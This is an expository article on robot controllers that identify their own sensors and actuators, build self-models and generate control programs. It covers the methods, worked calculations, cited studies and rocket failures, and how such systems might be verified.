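# Robot Controllers That Find Their Own Sensors and Actuators and Generate Their Own Control Programs: How They Work and How They Could Be Verified

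## What a self-configuring controller does and what must be shown about it

A self-configuring controller is a control system that works out what machine it has to drive and then produces its own control program for that machine. The machine, or platform, may be an arm, a vehicle or an aircraft. Engineers normally write a control program for one platform, using its drawings and test data. For a self-configuring controller, they write only the generator, which is the fixed software or training process that produces control programs. The program that moves the motors is generated later, on a platform the engineers may never have seen. The appeal is largely that this saves labour. *Control of Unknown Quadrotors from a Single Throw* (Blaha, Smeur and Remes, 2024) notes that designing and tuning a drone's controller takes time, and that every hardware change requires engineers to repeat the analysis,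 tuning and testing.

### Why an ordinary controller fits only one body

Sensors measure quantities such as joint angle or rate of rotation, and actuators, such as motors, act on the machine. The controller turns sensor signals into actuator commands using a rule that lecture slides from the University of Illinois call the control law. When the motors move the machine, the sensor readings change and the controller adjusts its commands, forming a feedback loop. According to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a control textbook by Åström and Murray, feedback lets a machine keep working as intended even when some of its parameters change. However, feedback can also make a machine unstable, and it carries sensor noise into the motion.

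A simple model shows how much change a loop will bear. Take an aircraft rotating about one axis at a rate ω. The controller opposes the rotation with a command u = −kω, where the gain k is a number some engineer chose. The aircraft responds with an angular acceleration bu. Here b is the control effectiveness: how much the measured motion changes for each unit of command. The rotation then obeys

dω/dt = −kbω.

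If kb is 10 per second, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 in one second. An aircraft with twice the moment of inertia has half the b, so it still settles, but more slowly. If swapping two wires on the original aircraft reverses the sign of b, the disturbance grows by the same factor in one second, unless the motors reach their limits first.

A unit error can reduce the delay that a control loop tolerates. A gyroscope that reports degrees to a program written for radians multiplies the effective gain by 57. The loop above would still be stable at that gain if it acted instantly, but with a delay T between measurement and response it is stable only while kbT stays below π/2. The wrong units therefore cut the delay it can tolerate from 157 milliseconds to less than 3.

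So a person specifies these details by hand. PX4's *Actuator Configuration and Testing*, part of the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, describes how the user enters the number of motors, each motor's position in metres from the centre of gravity, and its spin direction, then assigns each motor to the output that matches its wiring. PX4's *Airframe Reference* shortens this work for common designs by listing predefined airframes with the motor order and spin directions already set.

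People sometimes connect actuators incorrectly, and the mistake can be expensive. In November 2020 a European Vega rocket lost control after its upper stage ignited, eight minutes into the flight, and two satellites were lost. ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020) reports that a misleading assembly procedure had led to crossed connections in the actuators that steer the stage, which inverted the steering commands. The commission of enquiry did not blame the qualification of the design. Several rounds of checks before launch missed the inversion because some of the prescribed checks did not agree with the requirements. A controller that measured the effect of its own actuators might have caught it, but it would have needed a safe moment to move them and a correct measurement.

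### The five steps

Here, "body" means the robot's actuators, sensors, shape and mass. A controller that configures itself for a new body has to do five jobs that an engineer would otherwise do.

1. List the parts. Some parts carry a descriptor, a machine-readable statement of what the part is and how to use it. Others are just a wire that responds or does not.
2. Learn which command moves what, and which reading measures what. Without descriptors this takes excitation, meaning commands whose only purpose is to reveal what the actuators do.
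3. Model the body. The result is a self-model, an estimate of the body's geometry and dynamics.
4. Generate a control program from the self-model.
5. Revise the program when the body changes, because a part has broken or someone has added a load.

Hardly any real system does all five without help. PX4 partly automates the second step for multirotors. After a person removes the propellers, the software spins one motor, waits for the person to click on the motor that moved, and then spins the next. In *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Visually Guided Movement*, Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani (2005) removed the need for a person in that step. Their robot started with no record of what kind of signal each sensor gave or what its actuators did. It made random movements, built a map of its sensors from the readings, and then used the map to learn what its actions did. The method relied on the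 assumption that small movements mostly change the readings smoothly.

Factory systems tend to automate a different part of the job. Verl and Naumann's *Automatic Generation of Executable Code for a Robot Cell* presents a cell controller that reads descriptions of the devices and processes in a robot cell and offers the user commands that do not depend on the particular devices. A person still uses those commands to define the task. The modular arm IMPROV goes further and derives both its model and its controller from data stored in its modules. Systems are therefore self-configuring to different degrees, and any claim about one has to start by stating which steps people still perform.

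### A box on an unfamiliar aircraft

The example used throughout is a controller box bolted to a four-rotor aircraft that the controller's makers have never seen. The box contains a gyroscope, which measures rotation about three axes, and an accelerometer, which measures every acceleration except that due to gravity. Its four outputs connect to the aircraft's four motors. The aircraft steers with its rotors alone, without a rudder or flaps. It tilts when the rotors on one side push harder than those on the other, and it turns about the vertical axis because a spinning rotor twists the frame the opposite way.

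At power-on the box has no record of which output drives which rotor, where the rotors sit, which way they spin, how hard they push or how quickly they respond. It also has no record of the aircraft's mass, how that mass is distributed, where the box sits relative to the centre of gravity or the angle at which it was bolted on. While the aircraft sits on the ground, the accelerometer measures which way is up relative to the box, but not which way the rotors push.

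Much of this ignorance fits into one table of numbers. Write u for the four motor commands, f for the force per unit of mass and τ for the turning effect, each of the last two with three components. Near steady running,

(f, τ) = G u,

where G has six rows and four columns, and each column describes what one motor does. Blaha, Smeur and colleagues (2024), in *Flying a Quadrotor with Unknown Actuators and Sensor Configuration*, observe that not knowing the sensor's orientation is equivalent to not knowing where the actuators are. If the box can estimate G in its own axes, it has no need of a drawing that shows the front of the aircraft.

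The sensor's position is a separate difficulty. An accelerometer away from the centre of gravity also measures centripetal acceleration when the aircraft rotates, equal to the square of the rotation rate times the sensor's distance from the axis of rotation. The Delft University of Technology group, which wrote both drone papers, launched its aircraft spinning at about 10 radians per second. At that rate, an offset of one centimetre adds roughly 1 metre per second squared to the reading, or a tenth of gravity.

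The example stays close to what the Delft group flew. In the single-throw paper, the box was given the position and orientation of its sensors and the fact that four rotors pointed upwards. In the later paper, it started without this information but needed some help. To locate the sensor, a person first throws and catches the aircraft twice, about a metre high, spinning it around different axes. The researchers computed the offset from the logged throws on another computer and typed it in, although they say the box could do the computation itself. They tested the unknown orientation by rotating the readings in software rather than remounting anything, and the estimate was accurate to within about three degrees. An outside camera system supplied position and heading.

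The method also assumed that the aircraft could hover, and position control worked only for misalignments that did not change the heading axis. Such conditions define the admissible bodies, which are the stated range of platforms on which a generator is claimed to work. The word "unknown" in a paper's title always means unknown within such a range.

### Tuning a program and generating one

In the Delft work, a person wrote the control law, which stays the same from one aircraft to the next, and the box only tunes its parameters. The box fits thirteen numbers for each motor, 52 in all, and derives four feedback gains. Six of the thirteen describe how the rotor's thrust pushes and turns the aircraft, three describe the twist when the rotor speeds up or slows down, and four describe the motor.

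Adjusting parameters is also what control engineers usually mean by adaptation. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) defines an adaptive controller as one with adjustable parameters and a mechanism for adjusting them. NASA and Honeywell staff wrote the report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it is not FAA policy. Its glossary has a separate entry for genetic programming, a method modelled on biological evolution that searches for whole computer programs. Generation in this stronger sense also determines the program's structure, including which routine runs when and which sensor feeds which calculation.

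"Generated program" covers whatever the generator produces for one body, whether code, a trained network or only a set of parameters. Training a neural network is, strictly speaking, tuning, because a person fixes the network's layout and training fits the weights. For purposes of evidence, though, a trained network is much closer to a new program, because a reviewer can learn almost nothing from the layout about what the machine will do.

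The distinction matters because, for a tuned law, a reviewer only has to ask which parameter values keep it stable and how wrong the estimates can be. In the one-axis model, the sign of b had to be right, but its size could be some way off. The Delft flights look similar. For two of the four motors, the fitted effect on turning about the vertical had the same sign as the value calculated from bench tests but was more than twice as large. The box still stabilised the aircraft in all 57 launches, although usable logs survive only for the last 20. Blaha and colleagues caution that the bench values are also uncertain, so the difference does not measure the error of the fit. For a program whose structure is new, nobody has worked out in advance which errors it can tolerate.

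It also matters when the learning happens. The FAA report describes adaptive software as software able "to change behavior at runtime" in response to changes in its environment, the system's configuration, available resources or other factors. A self-configuring controller fits this description because a new body is a new configuration. The report's working definition of an adaptive system is narrower and requires active feedback from the system's actual response. Under that definition, a program that picks parameters from a table according to airspeed and temperature is not adaptive, because somebody worked out the entries beforehand. A controller that reads a descriptor and loads a matching stored program is not adaptive either, though it does configure itself.

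Learning before release is the easiest to test, because engineers can freeze the result and test the same version that flies. Learning in service may go on continuously or only at intervals. Wilkinson and colleagues note that only someone who has such a system's learning history can predict its performance. The four-rotor box falls between these cases. Its makers freeze the generator before release, but the box still learns briefly in service, doing its fitting during 450 milliseconds of excitation while the aircraft is falling.

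### What has to be shown

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that those requirements are right for the intended use. Suppose the box must stop the aircraft tumbling within two seconds of launch. It might pass every test of this requirement, but an aircraft launched from the ground to a height of 3.5 metres lands after 1.7 seconds. Only validation would reveal that the two-second limit is too long to be useful.

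Certification is formal acceptance by an authority or assessment body that the evidence is sufficient. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, describes the underlying judgement that deploying a given system in a given context will not pose unacceptable risks. Traditionally, developers comply with a standard by following prescribed processes and producing prescribed evidence, as with the objectives for airborne software, and the argument that links the evidence to safety stays largely implicit. A safety case is an explicit, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. "Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers claims about security and other properties.

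Rushby suggests that parts of such a case could take the form of a theorem,

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which reads: under assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the design S satisfies the requirement R. The assumptions deserve as much suspicion as the design. On a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, the unit that supplies motion data to the autopilot restarted with two faulty accelerometers. Its restart procedure assumed at most one, and the autopilot threw the aircraft about in response to what were essentially random inputs. Partial evidence is a further weakness. According to *Architecting Trustworthy Self-adaptive Systems* (2019), a conference tutorial proposal, work on self-adaptive software typically shows that one aspect is correct, such as the underlying platform, the controller's functions or the decisions to adapt, and an assurance case needs more than that.

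The central problem with a self-configuring controller is that the S in the theorem does not yet exist when the assessor reads the case. The evidence can be about the generator, and show that every program it could produce for any admissible body meets R. It can be about each generated program, which a person or a tool then has to check after the box is connected to the body and before the program controls the motors. Or it can be about limits that hold whatever the generator and its programs do. Trapp and Schneider describe a similar choice for the safety of adaptive systems, between predicting every possible adaptation at design time and catching failures at run time. Catching failures would spare developers from assuring the adaptation itself, but Trapp and Schneider judged that such methods were still of very limited effectiveness in practice. Limits also have to cover the time before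 any program exists. The Delft box cuts a motor's test short if the aircraft's spin uses up too much of the gyroscope's remaining range, because beyond that range the box would lose track of the aircraft's attitude and could not recover.

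## Finding out which sensors and actuators are attached

A controller on an unfamiliar machine can find its parts by reading descriptors that the parts carry, or by sending commands and measuring what changes. Reading descriptors is quick and requires no movement, but it works only for parts that have them, and they were usually written before the part was installed. Sending commands lets the controller measure the part as installed, but it takes time and something has to move.

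### Reading a descriptor

Most descriptor systems follow the same sequence. The controller detects a device on the bus (the wiring that several devices share) and reads its identity. It uses the identity to fetch a descriptor, then picks a driver, a small program that turns general requests into that device's own commands. Finally, it publishes the capability by adding an entry to a list where other software can find it.

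IEEE 1451, a family of standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the early steps. IEEE 1451.4 adds a small memory chip to an ordinary analogue sensor. The controller sends a reset pulse down the wire, and any chip on the wire responds with its own pulse. The chip holds an electronic data sheet, whose first 64 bits identify the sensor: 14 bits for the manufacturer, 15 for the model, 11 for the version and 24 for the serial number. The calibration figures follow, packed together without labels, and a template number indicates which published layout decodes them. With the right template, the controller can convert an accelerometer's voltage into an acceleration. The wrong template may produce a believable but incorrect value.

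The US Air Force Research Laboratory extended the idea to whole satellites in its Space Plug-and-Play work, which aimed to cut the time needed to assemble a small satellite to days. Each device's descriptor is a text document that lists the messages the device can send and the commands it accepts. For a device without built-in support, a small interface board stores the descriptor and sends it to a directory on the satellite's network. A program that uses the sun's direction queries the directory for that kind of data and receives the address of a device that supplies it. The programmer doesn't need to know which company made the sun sensor or which socket it uses. Every supplier must use the same word for the same quantity, so the project also needed a shared dictionary.

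Software can match drivers to devices in a similar way. Perrone Robotics' patent *General purpose robotics operating system* summarises an earlier Evolution Robotics patent in which software detects a robot's hardware, receives a request for a type of resource, and selects an available device of that type along with its driver. Both patents describe claimed inventions, so neither is evidence of how often the matching succeeds.

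If each of the four motors on the unfamiliar aircraft had such a descriptor, the box could identify them as electric motors and read their serial numbers and maximum currents. It would still have none of the columns of the table G, which gives each motor's effect on the aircraft. The motor factory had no record of which corner of the frame each motor would occupy, and even the spin direction depends on the order in which somebody connected the motor's three wires. Descriptors can provide more information when the design restricts how parts fit together, as with the data stored in the modules of the IMPROV arm.

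### Describing a whole robot

A description file can supply the missing arrangement if somebody writes one for the complete machine. The most widely used format, the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), represents a robot as a tree of rigid links connected by joints. According to *Beyond URDF* (Klein-Seetharaman and Rakita, 2025), a URDF file contains the offset, axis and limits of each joint, the inertial properties of each link and, optionally, files that give the links' shapes. It does not state how many independent movements the robot has, so every program that needs this number must count the joints itself. The original format also cannot represent closed loops of links, which many grippers and legs contain.

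Those gaps are fairly easy to fill with extensions or extra computation. A harder one is that the file gives a joint's geometry but not its purpose. Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou (2026) tried to recover the purpose automatically in *Taxonomy-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Grounding of Robot Kinematics*. Their software strips a URDF file down to its tree of names and joints, then uses a language model to assign the pieces to categories supplied by a person. It first identifies sensors and removes them from the tree, then does the same for grippers, wheels or legs, and finally arms and heads. It runs each query several times and takes the majority answer.

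Dussard and colleagues discuss results for five robots. On a small four-legged robot, the software correctly decoded abbreviations such as "HL_KFE" as parts of the hind left leg. On Ingenuity, the helicopter that NASA flew on Mars, it grouped the rotor blades correctly but classified the four landing legs as the base of a walking robot, because each leg has a joint that can rotate. They count this as a success in capturing the helicopter's shape, which may be fair if the goal is to catalogue shapes. But a controller also needs information on whether a motor or a spring drives each joint, and the software had nothing to indicate which. A controller that relied on this classification would generate a walking program for the landing legs, which cannot walk.

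The method also fails when the links have uninformative names like "link_01", so much of what it recovers was already in the file, in the descriptive names an engineer had given the links.

### One autonomy package on several vehicles

Another approach is to agree on a standard interface and make each vehicle's manufacturer responsible for implementing it. The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS) began as a US Defense Department effort, and the engineering body SAE International later published it as a set of standards. A program can query a JAUS vehicle for the services it offers, then request a push along an axis or a turn about one, as a percentage of what the vehicle can deliver. The same message works for a tracked robot and a boat, although 40 per cent of maximum effort is a very different force on each.

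The US Air Force is pursuing a newer version of the idea with a standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In February 2026, the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced that semi-autonomous test flights had started with RTX Collins's autonomy software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44. The YFQ-42 followed commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026).

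Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's official page, lists a flight in which the YFQ-44A switched in mid-air from Shield AI's software to software from its own manufacturer, Anduril. The page also claims that autonomy software can move between platforms in hours rather than months. Smith (2026) reported in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that the Air Force made the technical standard public in July 2026. The Air Force had still not chosen a software supplier by 28 September, when the general in charge said a decision was close, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

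These flights are good evidence that different companies can make software that works through one interface. However, the evidence comes from the Air Force and its contractors, and it consists of successful demonstrations without a count of failed attempts. The software also had a different job from the four-rotor box's. Smith notes that A-GRA separates mission software from the safety-critical flight systems. The mission software, which can be moved between aircraft, determines where to fly, and each manufacturer's own flight controls determine how to move the surfaces and the engine. A-GRA makes autonomy portable largely by leaving the manufacturer to establish which wire moves which surface, so the mission software doesn't have to find out.

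### What a correct descriptor can miss

Even if a part's descriptor is accurate, a controller that relies on it can be wrong about the machine, for example when the part is installed the wrong way round. In July 2013 a Proton-M rocket carrying three navigation satellites lost control and crashed at Baikonur about 33 seconds after lift-off. The investigating board found that the yaw-axis angular-rate sensors had been fitted 180 degrees out of position (Russian Space News, 2013). To test this, the board deliberately fitted a sensor wrongly to a mock-up, which produced marks matching those on three of the six sensors from the wreckage.

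The board's experiments confirmed that a sensor could be installed the wrong way round with its connector properly attached. Ground tests could not detect the error with the control methods then in use, according to the commission's report, which is quoted in Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013). Russia's Investigative Committee traced the mistake to 2011, when workers fitted the sensors. It alleged that the head of a military inspection office had removed the sensor installation from his list of checks, partly because it had caused no trouble for a long time.

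A routine electrical check would not have been enough, because a rate sensor on a stationary rocket reads almost zero whichever way up the sensor is mounted. The only rotation it can measure is the Earth's, at 15 degrees an hour. Comparing the three sensors with each other would not have helped either, because all three were wrong in the same way. If each had carried an electronic data sheet, the controller would have read three correct data sheets and found three healthy sensors. According to the journalist Anatoly Zak, whose report AmericaSpace repeats, each sensor had an arrow on the outside that was meant to point towards the top of the rocket. That detail comes from the press rather than from the board.

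Actuators that identify themselves might have helped in the loss of the European Vega rocket in 2020, where two inverted cables crossed the connections, as SpaceNews reports. If each actuator had sent its identity over a bus, the controller could have addressed the right one regardless of which cable led where. But two actuators of the same model have identical descriptors apart from the serial number. Somebody would still have had to record which serial number was on which side, and that record is as easy to get wrong as a wiring procedure. According to ESA, the enquiry commission instead recommended immediate extra inspections and tests on the next two rockets, whose parts were already wholly or partly built, followed by permanent changes to manufacturing and final acceptance.

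Mounting angle and sign therefore depend on the installation, so even a perfect descriptor supplied with the part cannot include them. Delay also depends on the installation. A data sheet may give the time a sensor takes to produce a reading, but the bus, the filters and other programs on the same processor add to it. On an aircraft spinning at 10 radians per second, an attitude reading that is 20 milliseconds old is off by 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees.

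A device's descriptor can be false, because any device on an unprotected bus can send any data. In 2014 the security researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell demonstrated this with USB, the most common plug-and-play bus, by altering a memory stick's firmware so that computers accepted it as a keyboard. A checksum catches accidental damage to a descriptor but not forgery, because the forger can compute a new checksum. A manufacturer's digital signature shows who wrote the descriptor, but someone could still copy a genuine signed descriptor into a counterfeit part. The controller can detect such a copy if each genuine part has its own secret key and uses it to answer a new random challenge each time. This proves only which part answered, so a genuine sensor fitted upside down would still pass.

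### Sorting unlabelled sensors by how they behave

Experiments can reveal some of what descriptors leave out. In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Benjamin Kuipers at the University of Texas, Pierce (1995) gave a learning program control of a simulated robot without labelling any of the sensor or motor signals. The program received 29 numbers from the sensors and could send two to the motors. Twenty-four of the sensors each measured the distance to the nearest object in a different direction around the robot, though one was broken and always returned 0.2. The other five numbers came from a battery gauge and a four-part compass. The two motor signals set the speeds of the left and right treads.

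The program chose a random motor command, held it for one second, and repeated this for several minutes while it recorded the sensors ten times a second. It then compared every pair of sensors in two ways. One comparison was of their values at each moment, for which a simple measure is the average gap between the readings xᵢ and xⱼ over T samples:

d(i, j) = (1/T) Σ |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)|.

The other comparison looked at how often each sensor took each value, regardless of when. Sensors that point in neighbouring directions usually see the same wall at about the same distance, so they score as close on both comparisons. The program used these scores to separate the 23 working distance sensors from everything else. It then treated the scores as distances between the sensors and used them to put the sensors in order, much as someone could draw a rough map from a table of distances between towns.

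Once the program knows how the sensors are ordered, it can work out what the motors do. When the robot turns, the pattern of readings slides around the ring, and when it drives forward, the readings ahead shrink while those behind grow. Pierce's program measured how this pattern moved, on average, under each of a range of motor commands. It then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the few independent components that account for most of the variation in a set of data. These components define the robot's basic actions. For a tread-driven robot, the natural ones are turning and driving, so the program ends up with one control for each action instead of one for each tread.

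Pierce repeated the work in rooms of several shapes, but always in simulation and in surroundings where nothing else moved. The method also needs many similar sensors. The four-rotor box has three gyroscope readings and three accelerometer readings, with no ring or grid to reconstruct, so it would learn very little from grouping them.

Comparing raw values has another weakness. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity but one of them has the opposite sign. Their readings could be far apart even though each predicts the other perfectly. Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani, in *From Unknown Sensors and Actuators to Actions Grounded in Sensorimotor Perceptions*, based their system on information theory, which avoids the problem. The distance between two sensors X and Y is

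d(X, Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X),

where

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y).

The sum runs over all pairs of values. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X once Y is known. The distance is zero when each sensor's reading determines the other's, whatever their units or signs. For example, if one sensor returns 0, 1, 2 or 3 equally often and a second always returns 3 minus the first, the average gap between their readings is 2. That is more than the 1.25 expected from two unrelated sensors with the same range and frequencies. Yet their information distance is 0 bits, compared with 4 bits for the unrelated pair.

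A dead sensor that always returns one value has no uncertainty, so the formula makes its distance from another sensor equal to the other sensor's uncertainty. The dead sensor therefore appears close to a battery gauge that hardly changes. Dividing the distance by the pair's joint uncertainty, H(X, Y), removes this effect, because a dead sensor then scores 1, the maximum, against any sensor that varies.

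Estimating the probabilities also takes data. If the software sorts each sensor's readings into ten bins, it must fill a table of 100 cells for every pair of sensors. After one minute at ten readings a second, two unrelated sensors will appear to share about 0.1 bit of information by chance. In practice the figure is higher, because successive readings resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of independent readings.

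More seriously for a controller, the information distance discards the sign. It would have placed an inverted Proton sensor at zero distance from an upright one. The sign has to come from the later stage, in which Olsson and colleagues had their robot learn what each action did to its sensors. That stage is enough for simple damping of a rotation. If the controller measures its actuators through an inverted rate sensor, it gets the wrong sign for the control effectiveness b and reverses its gain k, which cancels the sensor's inversion. This no longer works once the controller combines that sensor with an upright one or receives a command to turn left.

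### Testing whether a command has any effect

Random movement can also answer a more basic question: which of the things that a robot's sensors detect are part of the robot? Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, treat it like a clinical trial. Time is divided into stages, and in each stage the controller sends one of Q signals or sends nothing. It draws the order at random, so that a gust of wind or another robot is no more likely to coincide with one signal than with another. For each signal, each object in view and each measured feature of that object, the controller computes a difference in means:

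effect = (average change when it sent the signal) − (average change when it sent nothing).

A difference can arise by luck, so Sun and colleagues apply a Fisher randomisation test. The test assumes that the signal never has any effect, in which case the object would have moved exactly as it did whatever the order of the signals. The software therefore shuffles the labels "signal" and "nothing" many times and recomputes the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. If it is below a threshold, usually 5 per cent, the software concludes that the signal controls the object. The test works for small numbers of trials and does not assume that the noise follows a bell curve.

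The threshold should be stricter when there are many tests. Suppose the controller has four signals and can see ten objects, each with three features, which makes 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 tests. If none of the signals did anything, a 5 per cent threshold would still produce about six false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/120, or about 0.00042.

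A short experiment cannot reach that threshold. With five trials of a signal and five of nothing, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. In the most extreme result, the object moves further in all five signal trials than in any of the others. Counting the mirror image of that result, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, so the corrected test would reject the connection even if the actuator and sensors worked perfectly. Seven trials of each are still not enough, at 2/3,432. With eight, the smallest p-value drops to 2/12,870, or 0.00016. Because the four signals can share the same eight trials of nothing, the whole experiment takes 40 stages instead of 25.

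Using too few shuffles can also produce a misleading p-value. The algorithm that Sun and colleagues publish calculates the p-value by counting the shuffles that match or beat the real result and dividing by the total. Suppose the controller ran five trials of each and only 100 shuffles. Even for the most extreme result, there is a 45 per cent chance that no shuffle would match it. The p-value would then be reported as zero, which passes any threshold, although the true value is 0.008. A standard remedy is to add one to both the count and the total.

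Sun and colleagues tried the method on nine simulated scenes, five of which are shown in the table. Recall is the share of the body parts that the software found, and precision is the share of the objects it identified as body parts that really belonged to the body.

| Simulated body | Recall at 5% | Recall, corrected | Precision at 5% | Precision, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.800 | 0.560 | 0.663 | 0.515 |
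| Robotic arm | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.257 | 0.650 |
| Group of drones | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.528 | 0.990 |
| Group of lights | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.652 | 0.995 |
| Robotic dogs, drones and lights together | 0.645 | 0.557 | 0.386 | 0.588 |

For the drones and the lights, the correction removes nearly all the false findings with almost no drawback. For the arm at the 5 per cent threshold, roughly three out of four objects that the software identified were not part of the arm. The correction reduces this to about one in three, still too many for a program that will drive the arm.

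For the arm, specificity (the share of outside objects that the software correctly left out) fell from 0.914 to 0.812 as precision rose, while recall barely changed. This cannot happen on a single set of trials, because removing false findings raises both precision and specificity. Averaging over rounds could explain some of the discrepancy, but the rows may not be comparable, so the gain in precision is best treated as approximate.

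On the humanoid, the correction raised specificity from 0.815 to 0.885 but lowered both recall and precision. Recall fell from 0.800 to 0.560, so the software missed 44 per cent of the body. Precision probably dropped because rounds in which the software found nothing scored zero. This would also explain why a simpler baseline method had a precision of at most 0.140 on the humanoid, even though it never named a wrong object. A missed part can be more dangerous than a false one, because a controller that has missed its own elbow may swing it into something, while a controller that wrongly counts a nearby box as part of its arm will probably detect that the box does not respond to its commands.

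In the mixed scene, which most resembles a machine with many kinds of parts, the corrected test found just over half of the body. More trials helped, though the benefit slowed after about 310 stages. All the tests were simulated, with every object in view but some sensor error added. Sun and colleagues say that tests on physical hardware are still to come.

The method also assumes that a signal affects only the stage in which the controller sends it. This assumption fails for an aircraft if the measured feature is its angle, because a brief push leaves the aircraft rotating long afterwards. Measuring the change in rotation rate instead fixes most of the problem, provided the motor has time to slow down between pushes.

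Finally, the test identifies whatever responds to a signal, so it can also pick up things outside the robot's body. Sun and colleagues added a mirror to one set of scenes and counted it as a success when the software found the reflections too. A reflection depends on the robot's commands, as does a shadow or a cup that the arm is pushing. To exclude these, a controller needs another test, such as whether the connection remains when the robot moves somewhere else.

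### Moving before knowing what will move

During excitation, the controller has to send a command to learn what the command does, so it cannot use what it has learned to choose a safe first command. The limits have to come from elsewhere, most naturally from the list of admissible bodies. Suppose the makers of the four-rotor box exclude any aircraft that a single motor can accelerate faster than 500 radians per second squared at full command. If the acceleration falls at least in proportion to the command, a pulse at 10 per cent for 20 milliseconds leaves the aircraft rotating at no more than 1 radian per second. This bound applies only to aircraft on the list, and a person who bolts the box to a more powerful one may never have read the list.

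A controller can also start with a command too weak to have any measurable effect and double it until something moves. If the response is proportional to the command, the first movement detected will be less than twice the smallest the controller can measure. But friction can hold a joint still through several doublings and then let it jump, and many motor controllers ignore commands below a minimum, so the first movement may be larger. The controller therefore also needs a stopping rule that does not assume a proportional response, like the limit on spin in the Delft box.

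Gentler pulses make the experiment longer. The random error in a difference in means shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the pulse means that detecting the same actuator with the same confidence takes four times as many trials. An aircraft in free fall doesn't have that much time. If the box tried to fit the 40 stages of the worked example into the 450 milliseconds that the Delft box uses, each stage would last 11 milliseconds, which is too short for many motors to change speed much. The Delft box needs less time because it assumes that all four outputs drive rotors and measures only how strongly they do so.

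A random order can also put several pushes in the same direction in a row, which may drive an arm into its end stop. Pairing each push with an opposite one keeps the arm near its starting point. With this pairing, the randomisation test is valid only if it shuffles among the sequences that the controller could have sent.

People can make testing safer by removing the propellers, hanging the robot from a tether or clearing the room. Some of these precautions change the robot being tested. For example, running a motor without its propeller shows which output controls it, but not how much thrust it will produce or which way the aircraft will turn.

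Some actuators cannot be tested gently. Releasing the brake on a raised arm lets it fall, and a parachute release or an explosive bolt works only once. A controller should never activate these as a test, and the surest way to prevent it is a physical interlock that only a person can open. An output without a descriptor might be connected to any of them, so the cautious rule is to leave it alone until somebody has confirmed what it drives. This means a person must still do part of the job that the controller was supposed to take over.

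## Building a model of the body and deriving a controller from it

Once a controller has matched its outputs to its actuators, it needs to learn the body's geometry (where the links and joints are) and its dynamics (how strongly and quickly the body responds to commands). Controlling a slow-moving arm depends mostly on geometry, while controlling an aircraft in free fall depends almost entirely on dynamics. In both cases the controller fits a self-model to data from its own movements, then uses it to calculate commands.

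### Choosing movements that separate rival models

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines*, built a four-legged robot that inferred its own shape. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its main body. It started without any record of how its parts fitted together, and its software considered any flat arrangement of eight limbs. The procedure had five steps:

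1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software creates 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated robot, and improves them by a randomised search until their simulated tilts fit the recorded ones.
3. It searches for a new movement on which the 15 models' predictions differ most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software refits the models to all the data so far.
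5. After 16 rounds, the software takes the most accurate model and searches in simulation for a way to walk.

Suppose three models predict that one movement will tilt the robot by 4, 5 and 5 degrees, and that another will tilt it by −10, 2 and 15 degrees. The result of the first movement would fit all three models about equally well, but the result of the second would rule out at least two. Choosing movements this way reduces wear on the robot. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't make hundreds of thousands of trial movements, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. His robot needed about 260,000 simulations in each experiment but only 16 physical movements.

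Bongard and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods that used the same number of movements and about as much computing. They ran each method 30 times, then removed part of a leg and ran each another 30 times.

| | Random movements, one fit at the end | Random movements, refitting as data arrive | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the correct arrangement of limbs | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
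| Mean model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in the damaged leg's length | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

The count of correct arrangements is fairly weak evidence. If two methods were equally good, a gap as wide as 13 to 7 would turn up in about 17 per cent of comparisons. The error figures are more convincing, because before the damage the mean errors differed by more than the typical spread between runs.

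Even the best method found the wrong arrangement in 17 of 30 runs, and the robot could not detect this directly. The remaining disagreement among its models partly indicated the true error, with a rank correlation of 0.425, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Bongard and colleagues therefore chose the run whose models agreed most and used its best model for walking. A robot in the field that makes only 16 movements has just one run, so it cannot select among runs this way.

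The software generated 30 gaits from that one model, and the robot tried them all. The gaits moved it forward fairly consistently, unlike 30 random behaviours, though the distances differed from the predictions. After the damage, the robot returned to its earlier model, made 16 more movements and found a new gait. At this stage the software could change only the model's limb sizes, so it could not have represented a jammed joint. The mean error of 2.17 cm was about a fifth of the damaged leg's true length of 9.7 cm, so a rather crude self-model was evidently good enough for walking.

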